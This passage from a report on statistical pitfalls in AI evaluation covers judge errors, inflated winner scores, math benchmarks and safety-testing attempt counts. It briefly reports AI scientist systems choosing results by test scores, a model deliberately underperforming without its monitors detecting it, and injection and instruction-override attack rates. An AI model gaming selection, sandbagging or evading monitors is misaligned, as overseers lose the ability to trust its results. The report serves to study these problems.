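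But real judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight AI judges on answers to 500 competition math problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The submitted answer was correct almost exactly as often as before.

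On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, the system submitted a correct answer 4.8 percentage points more often. A team therefore has to test whether extra checks help on problems with known answers. For an open problem, it can only test them on solved problems of similar difficulty, and it can't be sure the judges do equally well on the open one. A different kind of check, such as a specialist's review or a formal proof, is more likely to catch an error that several AI judges share.

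### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the problem mathematicians posed. Someone has to translate the problem into Lean's language, and small choices can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing a number by zero gives 0. A translator who forgets this may turn a hard conjecture into one that is trivial to prove or disprove.

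Mistranslations tend to be more common among the statements a system proves than among those it tries, because a mistranslated problem is often much easier than the original. Suppose a system tries 1,000 formal statements, ten of which are mistranslated and easy, and proves all ten along with 1% of the other 990. Lean will then accept about 20 proofs, and half of them will be of mistranslated statements, although only 1% of the statements tried were faulty. Retrying also makes the system more likely to find a loophole if there is one.

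The remedy is for someone who knows the problem to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, preferably before the system starts. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. The check matters most when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Four days after OpenAI's October 2026 release, it was still missing for the results with complete Lean certificates.

### The inflated score of a winner

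A noisy score can mislead even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system on 100 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. By luck, a version will typically score about five points above or below 50 (the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5%). The highest of ten independent scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, so the winner will score about 57.7. Publishing only that score would overstate the system's ability by about 7.7 points.

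| Equally good versions tested | Average score of the winner on 100 questions | Average score of the winner on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 30 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

These figures assume that the versions succeed and fail independently. In practice, versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which makes their scores more alike and the inflation smaller. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the best of ten scores would be inflated by only 3.8 points.

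Choosing the winner is still sensible if the versions really differ. Suppose their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of five points. The winner of ten will score about 61 on average, but its true level will be about 55. The developer has found a better system than average, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Picking the best attempt in best-of-k can also give the user a better answer. In both cases, the mistake is to measure how good the choice is by the same score that decided it.

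The remedy is for the developer to pick the winner, stop changing it, and test it once on new questions. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so on average the new score equals the true level. With only 100 new questions, the score would still have a margin of error of about ten points, but it would be as likely to be too high as too low. Rerunning the winner on the old questions is not enough, because the developer may have picked the version that happened to suit those questions. A harness tuned on one set of open problems likewise needs testing on a new set.

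A test is no longer fresh if the developer discards a disappointing result and tries another version on it. If no new questions are left, the developer can at least publish the scores of all ten versions, so readers can see how far the winner is ahead of the others.

### AI scientist systems that choose by test score

Some AI systems now run experiments, choose among the results and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among results. The systems had to train models to sort sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented the task, so it couldn't have been in the systems' training data.

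In machine learning, researchers normally use training and validation data to develop a model and keep the test data for a final evaluation. To see whether the systems followed this practice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects with five candidate results each. In every project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training and validation data as on the test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices.

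| Candidate chosen, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices, ten for each project. Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Preferring a model that does well on unseen data is reasonable, but once a system has used the test scores to choose, it needs new data to measure how good its choice is, and neither system set any aside. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflated the scores in the finished papers, which would depend on how many candidates there were and how noisy the test was. Both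 systems date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems cherry-picked benchmarks. They offered the systems 20 data sets of varying difficulty and asked them to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each data set, 47% of its ideas that named data sets used ones from the easiest group. Without those scores, the figure was 18%. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four data sets on the list. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't favor data sets likely to give good results.

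Readers could hardly have detected these problems from the papers. For each of four kinds of flaw, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For selection by test score, it caught 32% of cases from the paper and 67% with the full record. It also raised false alarms on about a quarter of the sound projects either way, so such an audit can help people decide which projects to examine but can't establish whether a project is flawed.

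### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Selection can also begin before any experiment, when a researcher decides what to test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. They gave 26 language models the research questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and compared the models' hypotheses with the authors'. The authors had proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

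Bao and colleagues also examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null finding or null hypothesis had been falling, but it rose again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since the data don't show which researchers used AI. AI polishing alone probably doesn't explain it, because the share of null statements stayed the same when Bao and colleagues had a language model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

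Bao and colleagues then built a simulation in which AI produces more studies, makes their errors more alike and suppresses null statements. In the simulation, published estimates of small effects become too high, and science learns most at a moderate level of AI use. These results follow from the assumptions, and Bao and colleagues present them as an illustration, not as evidence. Their data show that AI models rarely propose null hypotheses, but not that AI systems hide failed experiments.

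### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard, which developers often cite. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

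Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own private model variants to argue that a company raises its Chatbot Arena score by choosing the best of several variants. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that testing before release can add more than 100 points, on the grounds that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. A 100-point lead on the site means winning about 64% of comparisons.

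A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add much less than 100 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score would have a standard deviation of about six points, and the best of ten equally good variants would gain about ten points by chance. A gain of 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Much of the gain would then be a real improvement on this leaderboard, though not necessarily in the model's usefulness elsewhere.

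The operators also replied that their policy prevents companies from just reporting their highest test score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison objected that a company can still look at all the private scores before it decides which model to release. Some of the luck in the private round carries over if the published score includes the private votes, but none does if it uses only votes cast after the choice, because those amount to a fresh test. Either way, readers don't learn how many variants the company tried or how the others did.

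Private testing also gives companies data they can train on, because every variant collects prompts and votes from real users. A fresh score can't remove that advantage. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the leaderboard set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each company, and permanently publish every score. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their main complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on the disputed simulation.

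### A search for inflated benchmark scores

If developers often chose benchmarks that favored their models, the models should look better on the benchmarks developers report than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found no significant sign of this when it compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had. The paper combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year.

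Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. A gap as large as the real one appeared in 22% of the splits on average, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale.

This is evidence against a very large bias, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Judging from the average p-value of 22%, a gap would have counted as significant only if it reached about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months. These estimates are rough because they assume that the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve.

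The comparison may also have made any bias look smaller than it was. A benchmark counted as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so the reported group included benchmarks that most of the other developers may never have tried to do well on. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, where developers couldn't choose which results to publish. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employed two of its five authors.

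A bias of 0.12 units would hardly matter for tracking AI progress over several years, but it could matter a great deal for comparing the leading models, because the top ten were all within about 0.2 units of one another. A bias too small for this test to detect could therefore still change which model appears best.

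## Fixing the problems and the budget before testing

The corrections described so far are mostly attempts to recover information that a developer didn't record or publish. An evaluator can avoid much of this work by choosing the problems and the limits before any system starts, and reporting the result on every problem. The size of the problem pool is then public, and nobody can adjust it to suit the results.

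Three projects do this for research mathematics. First Proof, run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that their contributors have solved but not yet published. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, uses unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires a Lean proof or disproof of an open conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's latest test and 3% of those in FrontierMath Erdős. A score therefore means little to readers who don't know how the test works.

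### Who picks the problems

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He chose only conjectures whose proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so one new idea might settle several of them.

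Three of the conjectures are about the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark contains one conjecture for each. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could raise a model's score by as much as 4.4 percentage points, more than the best model scored in the first test.

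An evaluator can also use whatever problems are available. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on all 353 statements from Erdős problems that the Lean community had translated by then. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. But some of the 353 were parts or variants of the same problem, and the nine came from only seven problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the system unambiguously resolved only four of those seven.

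Random sampling keeps the evaluator's taste from influencing which problems are tested. Jenne and colleagues drew 200 recent papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate. They still needed a filter to find conjectures that were open. One AI model had labeled 2,261 conjectures as open, and a stronger model then rejected 337 of them, or 15%.

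First Proof asks mathematicians for problems from their own research. Before its second batch, in spring 2026, the contributors tested their candidate problems on several AI models with a 30-minute limit, and the project dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, according to *First Proof Second Batch*.

Such screening keeps out easy problems, but it puts the models used for it at a disadvantage in the test. One of the four systems in the second batch, a Princeton harness called Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the screening models, while the other three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not used for screening. The disadvantage was probably small, since the screening removed only two problems.

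### Open problems or privately solved ones

Each contributor to First Proof already has a complete proof of their problem, at most eight pages long in the second batch and twelve in the third. Every problem is therefore solvable, and a failure always counts against the system. Contributors also register a statement in advance that describes the proof and estimates its difficulty, so nobody can decide afterwards that the problems the AI solved were the easy ones.

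These estimates were a poor guide to which problems would be hard for AI. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks for Problem 4, working on it a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks on Problem 5, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

A problem with a known short proof may be much easier than an open one, which is the weakness of this design. Open problems directly test whether a system can produce new mathematics, and the system can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist. But when a system fails on an open problem, the evaluator often can't tell whether the problem was slightly too hard for it or far beyond its ability.

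FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. One of its purposes, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, is to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI contributions to mathematics. AI companies had shown by then that their systems could solve important problems, but not what share of all important problems they could solve.

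Program-checked answers have two drawbacks. Most open problems ask for a general proof, which doesn't fit this format. And if the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, no system can succeed, because the program can only confirm an example. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason. The collection had 50 problems in August 2026, so a system that solved ten would have solved 20% of all the problems, but between 22% and 33% of the solvable ones.

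The programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", so a system could have solved either one and still failed. Evaluators are right to remove faulty problems, but they should then recalculate every system's score on the smaller pool. They should also check all the problems for faults, not only those whose results seem surprising.

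Lean avoids the problem of missing objects, because a system can prove that a conjecture is false. (A conjecture could in principle be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.) But the system has to write a formal proof, which can take far more work than finding the argument. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed to derive one deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A system that found such an argument within FrontierMath Erdős would probably run out of money before formalizing it.

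This helps explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. In First Proof, it could write ordinary prose, search the web and rely on there being a short proof. In FrontierMath Erdős, a pre-release version had no internet access and had to use Lean to resolve conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

### How many attempts, and with what budget

First Proof gives each system one shot at the ten problems and 24 hours to finish, with no limit on tokens. A harness can therefore make many attempts within its one shot. Costs in the second batch varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which answered a single prompt for each problem, cost $117 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness built mostly on the same model, cost $3,186, and a harness from UCLA cost $4,799.

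*ProofCouncil* reports that its harness solved six of the nine problems that both systems completed, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved four with a single prompt. The harness cost about $530 per solved problem and the single prompt about $26. The two additional solutions cost more than $1,500 each.

GPT-5.5 Pro could have attempted the whole set 27 times for the price of ProofCouncil's run. Nobody tested this, so we can't tell whether ProofCouncil did better because of its design or because it used more computing power. A user with 27 attempted proofs of each problem would also have to find the correct ones, which is part of what a harness does.

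A harness doesn't always help. In the third batch, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A third system, MerLean, also used Astra but solved only four.

FrontierMath Erdős limits spending to $300 per attempt, including any subagents, which makes scores easier to compare than in First Proof. However, when a developer cuts its prices, the same $300 buys more tokens, so a model's score could rise without any change in the model.

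### Who runs the system

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, shows why it matters to fix the problems and the budget before testing. The organizers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released the solutions. They enforced no rules for using AI and did not grade the answers.

*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI produced its entry using an internal model that was still in training. The model solved Problems 9 and 10 in the first weekend. Staff tried newer versions as training continued, and by OpenAI's estimate these solved at least three more problems, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after hearing from experts, and had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT. For some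 problems they submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

"Five of ten" therefore counts a problem as solved if any version of the model succeeded in any attempt and a person then picked the right proof, so it is not the success rate of a single version. The two problems solved in the first weekend are closer to what one version could do, though OpenAI didn't say how many attempts those took either. OpenAI published its proof attempts for all ten problems, so readers can see where the model failed. It also withdrew its initial judgment that the proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, and acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation.

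For the second batch, the organizers ran all four systems themselves on rented cloud servers and published the code, logs and costs. A developer could no longer retry a problem, help the model or choose among its answers. To keep this control, First Proof admitted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them, so the test did not measure stronger models inside AI companies.

Technical failures still required decisions. ProofCouncil's entry for Problem 6 stayed blank after a technical issue, while GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil's success rate is 60% if Problem 6 counts as a failure and 67% if it is excluded. Momus's developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls. An evaluator can prevent arguments over such cases by deciding beforehand which failures allow a retry.

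### Who grades the answers

ProofCouncil had one blank entry, so the referees in the second batch had 39 submissions to grade. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each submission to two or three of 30 experts. The editors then assigned it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a mathematical gap could still receive "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that a specialist could repair the gap and that nobody would need to check the repair.

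Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. This figure combines the results of four systems, much like a pass@4 in which each attempt uses a different system, so it can be higher than any single system's score. Sources differ on whether the best system solved six problems or seven. ProofCouncil's developers count six. First Proof (2026) wrote in October that the nine problems ProofCouncil solved in the third batch were two more than before, which implies seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best result at "six or seven".

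A proof could pass without being original. Three systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem. ProofCouncil's solution reused Schwartz's terminology and even his diagram labels without a citation. The referees considered this unacceptable in a human paper, but under the rules, poor citation could not lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions".

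First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, seven were correct and only four had adequate citations, so at most four would have passed a test that required both.

The organizers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

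| System in the third batch | Main model | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Its score for comparison with the other systems is 30%, the share of the whole pool it solved. Its 60% success rate on the problems it answered indicates how far a user can trust an answer from Siege, although five answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

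Ten problems also leave a wide margin of error. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, a score of nine out of ten has an exact 95% confidence interval of 56% to nearly 100%, and a score of seven out of ten has one of 35% to 93%. Combining batches would narrow these intervals, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against it because the problems and scoring rules changed. For the same reason, solving two more problems than in the previous batch is only rough evidence of progress. The next batch is due in January 2027.

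First Proof needs new referees for each new system. Lean can grade any number of attempts at FrontierMath Erdős, so experts only have to check the 68 statements once. For 50 of them, Adamczewski and Bloom used translations from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. They had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A separate program checks that each submission proves exactly the given statement. Without this check, a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof.

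### Two conjectures or five

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on all 68 conjectures, with one attempt at each. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The table combines GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run with its further attempts, which had larger budgets and various settings.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the successful attempts |
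|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring of nearly bipartite infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of graphs that avoid a given subgraph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
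| 56 other conjectures | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The first two conjectures make up the benchmark score, 2 of 68. The total of 5 of 68 includes every conjecture that GPT-6 Astra resolved at least once, whatever the budget. Both figures are correct, but a developer who quoted only the second would make the model look two and a half times as good. The difference comes from larger budgets as well as retries. Every success on the other three conjectures cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's limit.

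The successes were also concentrated on a few conjectures, with ten of the 14 on the first two. Dividing successes by attempts would therefore mostly show how often Adamczewski and Bloom had repeated attempts on the conjectures that were easy for GPT-6 Astra.

### Correcting a budget set at the wrong prices

Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572, because the software calculated GPT-6 Astra's cost using an older model's prices. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high.

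Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token count and accepted only successes that had cost at most $300 at the real prices. The benchmark score therefore excludes the $405 disproof about subset sums, which settled what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. The failures needed no correction, because an attempt that found nothing after spending more than $500 would also have found nothing with its first $300. If the software had charged too much instead, recalculating the costs could not have corrected the results, because some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with their full budget.

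One remaining flaw is that the tool showing the model its remaining budget understated its spending. When the model had spent $300, the tool displayed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had shown that the budget was almost gone, the model might have begun its Lean proof earlier and perhaps finished it. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this flaw because the alternative was to discard the run.

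With the correction in mind, we can describe the same model in three ways.

| What counts | Conjectures resolved | Total spending | Spending per resolved conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, limit of $300 | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| One attempt each, with the limit as it really was | 3 of 68 (4.4%) | About $37,000 | About $12,000 |
| All attempts, at any budget | 5 of 68 (7.4%) | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

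The $37,000 is an estimate, made up of $870 in total for the three successes and $545 to $572 for each of the 65 failures. After this first run, GPT-6 Astra needed more than $180,000 to resolve two further conjectures, or over $90,000 each. Someone deciding whether to continue such a search should use the $90,000 figure rather than the overall average of $44,000, which is lowered by the early successes.

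Someone planning a single run on a new set of similar conjectures should use the first row. Even then, two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true success rate between 0.4% and 10%, so resolving a conjecture could cost from $3,000 to $80,000.

### What a series of failures can show

The other four models scored zero, but this doesn't prove that their success rates were zero. As in the formula for pass@k, n independent attempts with success rate p all fail with probability (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is exactly 5%:

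upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher success rate would make n straight failures less than 5% likely. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

With 68 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 4.3%. When problems differ in difficulty, this limit applies to the average over the whole pool. Each of the four models could therefore have an average success rate as high as GPT-6 Astra's observed 2.9%, so the benchmark run alone can't rule out that Astra was lucky.

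The repeated attempts provide better evidence. After the benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom had GPT-6 Astra make eight more attempts at the two conjectures it had resolved, and all eight succeeded. By the same kind of calculation, its average success rate in such attempts is at least 69% (0.05^(1/8)). The other four models each tried both conjectures once, and all eight attempts failed. At a success rate of 69%, eight failures out of eight would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The older models as a group were clearly worse at these two conjectures, although two failures each are too few to judge any single model.

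For the 172 failed attempts on 56 conjectures, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.7%. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra has less than a 1.7% chance of resolving any of these conjectures in one attempt. The 56 were grouped afterwards because every attempt at them had failed, and the formula doesn't account for that selection.

The bound can be far too low. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 77 conjectures on every attempt, and tries each three times. About 56 conjectures will remain unresolved, since the chance of three failures in a row is 73%. All 168 attempts on these conjectures failed, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the true rate is 10%.

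We can avoid this error by choosing the group before looking at the results we want to use. After the benchmark run, 65 conjectures were unresolved even with the larger real budget. If the 172 attempts include that run, as Adamczewski and Bloom's wording suggests, GPT-6 Astra made about 120 further attempts at these 65 and succeeded in two. That is a rate of 1.7%, the same as the supposed upper bound for the 56. The 95% upper bound for two successes in 120 attempts is 5.2%, three times as high. This calculation is only a rough guide because it still treats attempts with different budgets and settings as equivalent.

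Even a valid bound on the average success rate would barely constrain the rate for any single conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom made about three attempts at each of the 56, and three failures rule out only success rates above 63%. The model could have a one-in-three chance per attempt of resolving one conjecture and no chance of resolving the other 55. It would then fail all three attempts at that one about 30% of the time, giving the same results as those observed. An evaluator can learn more about a particular conjecture only by making more attempts at it.

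### What happens when the problems get solved

In September 2026, Epoch AI concluded from the first results that AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon". By October 29, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI lists each solution as an official benchmark run, another attempt by Epoch AI, or work by outsiders.

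The 17 solutions are important for mathematics, but "17 of 68" is not a success rate for any system. It combines results from different models and budgets, possibly with human help, and outsiders didn't have to report their failures. The total is still more informative than a collection of announcements because the list was fixed, so nobody could add a conjecture to the list after solving it.

Later models may also learn published solutions in training. Among the models Epoch AI had tested by late October, no published knowledge cutoff was later than June 2026, which was before any of the solutions appeared. For newer models, Epoch AI can leave out conjectures resolved before the training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

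This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it changes the meaning of the score. The remaining conjectures are ones nobody has solved yet, so they are probably harder on average than the original 68. If Epoch AI removed all 17, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score would fall from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, although the model would be the same. A newer model that resolved two of the 51 would score only 4%, but it would have resolved two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra did not resolve in the benchmark run or in any of its further attempts.

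## Choosing an attempt count for safety decisions

A fixed number of attempts makes benchmark scores comparable, but that number may be wrong for a safety decision. The right number depends on who will use the system and what they lose when an attempt fails.

In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could break into a simulated company network, an attack that takes 32 steps. The model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A security team that wanted to use GPT-5.5 to test its own network would care about the 20% success rate per attempt, since every failed attempt wastes its time. But that rate understates how dangerous the model is, because an attacker can try again. At 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

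The number of attempts to allow for depends on the attack. A failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders, so the attacker may get only a few tries. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. If a working exploit is worth $1 million to that person and each attempt costs $300, the search pays off on average at any success rate above 0.03%. At a 0.03% success rate, a safety test with ten attempts would miss the ability 99.7% of the time.

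### Rare failures in a million runs

A company that deploys a model has to worry about ordinary use as well as attackers. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure, a million runs will produce 100 failures on average, and usually between 80 and 120 if the runs are independent. But a company that tests the model 10,000 times before deploying it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

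System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, contain failure rates this low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a robustness of 99.99%, or one successful attack in 10,000, in tests where users try to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the developer. A million attacks like those in the test would produce about 100 failures. A million ordinary conversations should produce far fewer, because most users aren't attackers.

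Comparing failures is clearer when rates are this close to 100%. Robustness against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of 3.56 percentage points cut successful attacks from 37,700 to 2,100 per million attempts.

We also can't tell from an average failure rate whether failures are spread evenly across queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 always makes the model fail and the others never do. A million different queries will produce about 100 failures. A tester who tries 1,000 queries ten times each has only a 10% chance of finding a failure, while a tester who tries 10,000 different queries once each has a 63% chance. If every query had the same small risk, both tests would have a 63% chance. Testers looking for rare failures should therefore usually add new queries before repeating old ones.

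OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs should appear about five times in a test of this size. If a type of failure never appeared, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, or 56 per million runs (the 95% upper bound). This bound applies only to tasks like those in the simulation. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

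### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk in a million queries from a much smaller test. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query with the unwanted behavior. If the behavior is writing a specific text, a developer can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, even when it is far too small to show up in samples.

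The method tracks how the highest elicitation probability rises as the test includes more queries. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of that probability follows a power law. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 10,000 typically has a probability of 10^−3. A hundredfold increase in queries has halved the exponent from −6 to −3, so another hundredfold increase should halve it again, to −1.5. The riskiest of a million queries would then have a probability of about 3%. A tester who sampled one response to each of the 10,000 queries would almost certainly not see the unwanted behavior, but a user who sent the riskiest of the million queries 100 times would have a 96% chance of getting it at least once.

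The forecast relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be included. In our example, if the riskiest of the 10,000 queries had a probability of 10^−4 instead of 10^−3, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The test set may also be too small to show how the extremes behave. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, but an attacker searches for the riskiest ones.

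### How tests understate ability

Announcements tend to make AI systems look better than they are, but safety tests can easily underestimate them. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on the simulated network was 20%, a single attempt would have had an 80% chance of failing, which could have led testers to conclude that it couldn't complete the attack. Even three attempts would all have failed about half the time.

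Refusals can also lower a score. On a test of finding errors in biological lab procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The higher figure is more relevant to the risk from someone who can get around the refusals. For some of the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI therefore tests a "helpful-only" version of the model.

More attempts won't reveal an ability if every attempt lacks the necessary tools or uses the same poor prompt. They also may not help if the model is failing on purpose. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. Repeated failures are good evidence of inability only if the model had the necessary tools and a good prompt, and wasn't failing on purpose.

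### The "Frontier Lag" audit

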